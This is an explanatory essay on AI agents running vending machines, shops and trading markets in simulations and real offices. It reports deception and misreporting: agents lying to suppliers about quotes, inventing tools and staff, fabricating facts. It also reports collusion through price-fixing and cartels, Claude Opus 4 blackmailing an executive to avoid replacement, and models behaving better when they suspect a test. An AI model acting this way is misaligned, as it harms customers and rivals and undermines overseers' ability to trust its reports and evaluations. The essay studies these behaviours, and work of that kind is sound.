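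Conduct has varied a good deal between versions of Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 misbehaved less and earned less than earlier models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result suggests but does not establish that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude.

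Claude Opus 5 also misbehaved in the Arena that summer. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had announced five days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, according to TechFeed.

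Both findings can be correct, because an agent's propensity to deceive depends on its surroundings, and agents in the Arena face a more drastic threat than most shopkeepers do. The Arena's instructions threaten underperforming agents with shutdown, according to hugobowne's notes in *Andon Labs* on one of Anthropic's system cards (reports a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks).

### Claude's office shop

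Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the task into the company's San Francisco office in spring 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks at a loss. Its instructions, similar to those in the simulation, were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero, but its customers could write to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and ask for anything.

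Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business, with additional machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added better search tools, customer records and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

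Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because so much else changed at the same time. For example, Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company built the system, and a fair test of his claim would need a person to run a similar refrigerator for the same colleagues.

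Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs employees regularly stepped in to help.

### Which errors the simulation predicted

#### Prices

Poor pricing was a problem in the original simulation before it was one in the office shop. In the simulation, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human participant (473 compared with 344) but finished with less money because it charged too little. In the office, Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

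The simulation, which used reference prices generated by GPT-4o, didn't cover the local facts that make a price foolish, such as a free alternative nearby. In the real shop, Claudius charged $3 for Coke Zero beside an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept charging it after a customer pointed this out.

#### Discounts

Customers in the original simulation never spoke, so it couldn't have predicted the most expensive habit of the real shops. Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked and gave some items away. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed to end discounts but resumed them within days.

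One of Andon Labs' machines, run by Claude Sonnet 4, did worse. During a "happy hour", it offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay that bill with the new credit. The agent canceled its happy-hour orders after someone asked whether the scheme was financially viable.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, was supposed to stop Claudius's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so its review added little, much as 500 similar agents can provide only as much information as two independent ones.

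Customers in the newer simulation, the Arena, demand refunds, but TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Those runs alone would suggest that AI shopkeepers are stingy, whereas the 2025 office trials would suggest that they give in to customers too easily. The models are about a year apart, so the difference could come from training or from the setting. Running Sonnet 3.7 in the Arena, or Opus 5 in an office, would help separate the two.

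The office customers were unusual too. Andon Labs says people at each site usually tried several times a day to fool or manipulate the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Anthropic later lent a machine to Wall Street Journal reporters for the same purpose, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock. An ordinary office would probably have fewer such customers, but a single one can exploit a machine that is open to the public.

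#### Invented facts

Agents in both settings lost touch with the facts. In the simulation, they wrongly treated goods as delivered or the business as closed. In the office, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, described a conversation with a fictional employee named Sarah, and promised to make deliveries in person wearing a blue blazer. The simulation was a good guide to this general weakness, though not to the specific errors in the office.

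In real conversations, agents also made things up to satisfy the person asking. An agent running on GPT-5 described an Amazon ordering tool it didn't have, including the tool's name and inputs. Another, on a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person pricing team and named its members when asked. Andon Labs says practically all the deception it found in its real machines was of this kind, while the lies in the 2026 simulations were mostly meant to get money out of suppliers and rivals. Again, the models differed as well as the settings, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting alone.

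#### Suppliers

There is much less evidence on suppliers. Claudius was good at finding sellers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But in the first phase its emails reached only Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling it, and in the second phase a person still had to make each purchase. Project Vend therefore can't show whether an agent that invents quotes in the Arena would also invent them when dealing with a real wholesaler, who might check them or refuse to deal with it again.

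#### Law, identity and kitchens

Some errors appeared only because real people came up with the situations that led to them. A customer proposed a fixed-price contract for January onions, and both Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. On another machine, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A human check before purchases stopped the sale.

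Agents also had trouble with their physical surroundings. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Willison relays Andon Labs' account of Mona, an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff expected them to explode. Vending-Bench has slots for small and large items but no oven.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

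In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, newer models think up their own businesses and try to sell to the public. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. All 15 lost money. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

These losses hardly conflict with the $15,515 that an earlier Astra made in the simulation. A simulated vending machine takes several days to receive its first stock, so it would probably also show a loss after 77 hours.

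A more important difference is where the customers come from. Vending-Bench gives every product a base level of sales, as though people were already walking past the machine. A new website starts with no visitors, and the rules of the real test prohibited unsolicited messages to potential customers. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. The simulation measures how well an agent serves existing demand, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could find customers.

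### Agents that trade on people's behalf

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, used agents on both sides of a sale, whereas a shop has an agent on only one side. Some agents represented customers looking for a restaurant or a home repair service, and others represented the businesses. The best models came close to the most valuable matches when the search system showed them suitable businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer did.

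The customers' preferences in that market were synthetic, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on Slack without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

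Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent ran on either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, chosen at random. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

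Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause than anything from the office shops. Employees exchanged goods only from one of the all-Opus versions, so the deals in the two mixed markets were hypothetical. Because the employees gave their instructions beforehand and couldn't intervene in any version, this is a less serious weakness than it would be in a study of human bargaining, where people often behave differently when no money will change hands.

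Employees with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the price effect should carry over to other markets where a stronger model bargains with a weaker one, but its size may not. The sellers in Project Deal were colleagues getting rid of things they didn't want, and one of them asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. A used-car dealer would write different instructions. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices in Project Deal, but Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive.

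### When a model suspects a test

The agent may also recognize the simulation, which complicates all the simulated results. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways, the simplest of which is to read what a model writes while it works. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in Vending-Bench, according to Claude World. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

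A second method is to show a model records of tests and of real use and ask which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it considers the question while running a shop.

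The third method is to change the model's internal activity directly. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and misbehavior increased in some cases. This is better evidence that awareness of being tested itself affects behavior, although suppressing these patterns may disturb other things too.

#### More careful or more ruthless

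That result and a 2025 Anthropic experiment both suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic grouped the runs by the model's own statements, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both its belief and its choice.

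In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs says that awareness of the simulation often helped the model excuse misconduct. But it still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. It also called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation", though it proposed price-fixing later in the same run.

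*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

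These reactions make sense if a model's behavior depends on the kind of test it infers it is in. It would show restraint in a blackmail scenario, which looks like a test of ethics, and try to win when selling soda for a year for the highest balance, which looks like a game. If it expected tricks in the game, it would become timid instead. If so, evaluation awareness could make a simulation understate misconduct in one case and overstate it in another, so no single correction for it would work.

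Fable 5.2's low rank is therefore a doubtful measure of its business skill. Its five real businesses might have provided a comparison without that suspicion, but they did a different job for just over three days. A closer test would have one model run the same vending machine twice, once in reality and once in a simulation that replays real customers' past messages and purchases.

#### A human player and a model

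Like Fable 5 with its simulated customers, people who play EVE or Diplomacy know they are in a game and may cheat because their victims lose little. In both cases, bad behavior in the game is weak evidence of bad behavior outside it.

People have more ways than AI models to tell a game from real business. A person playing EVE launches the game, sees it on a screen and can get up to make dinner, so they could hardly mistake a real shop for part of it. A model has only the text and tools it is given, and these can look alike in a simulated shop and a real one. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can tell a test from real business the way people tell a video game from life.

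A real shop can also look simulated to the agent running it. Claudius dealt with a wholesaler that was secretly Andon Labs, and it used Slack though its instructions had told it to expect email. The agent managing Andon Labs' San Francisco store wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that the company had given it "real consequences" when it could have used a simulation. This was true, but an agent in a well-made simulation could write the same sentence.

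Mistakes in this direction could be common even if a model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model runs 100 simulated shops and 10,000 real ones. It recognizes 90% of the simulations, and wrongly takes 5% of the real shops for simulations. It will then treat 90 simulated shops and 500 real ones as simulations:

`500 / (500 + 90) = 85%`

If the model cheats only when it believes that no real person will suffer, 85% of the shops where it cheats will have real customers.
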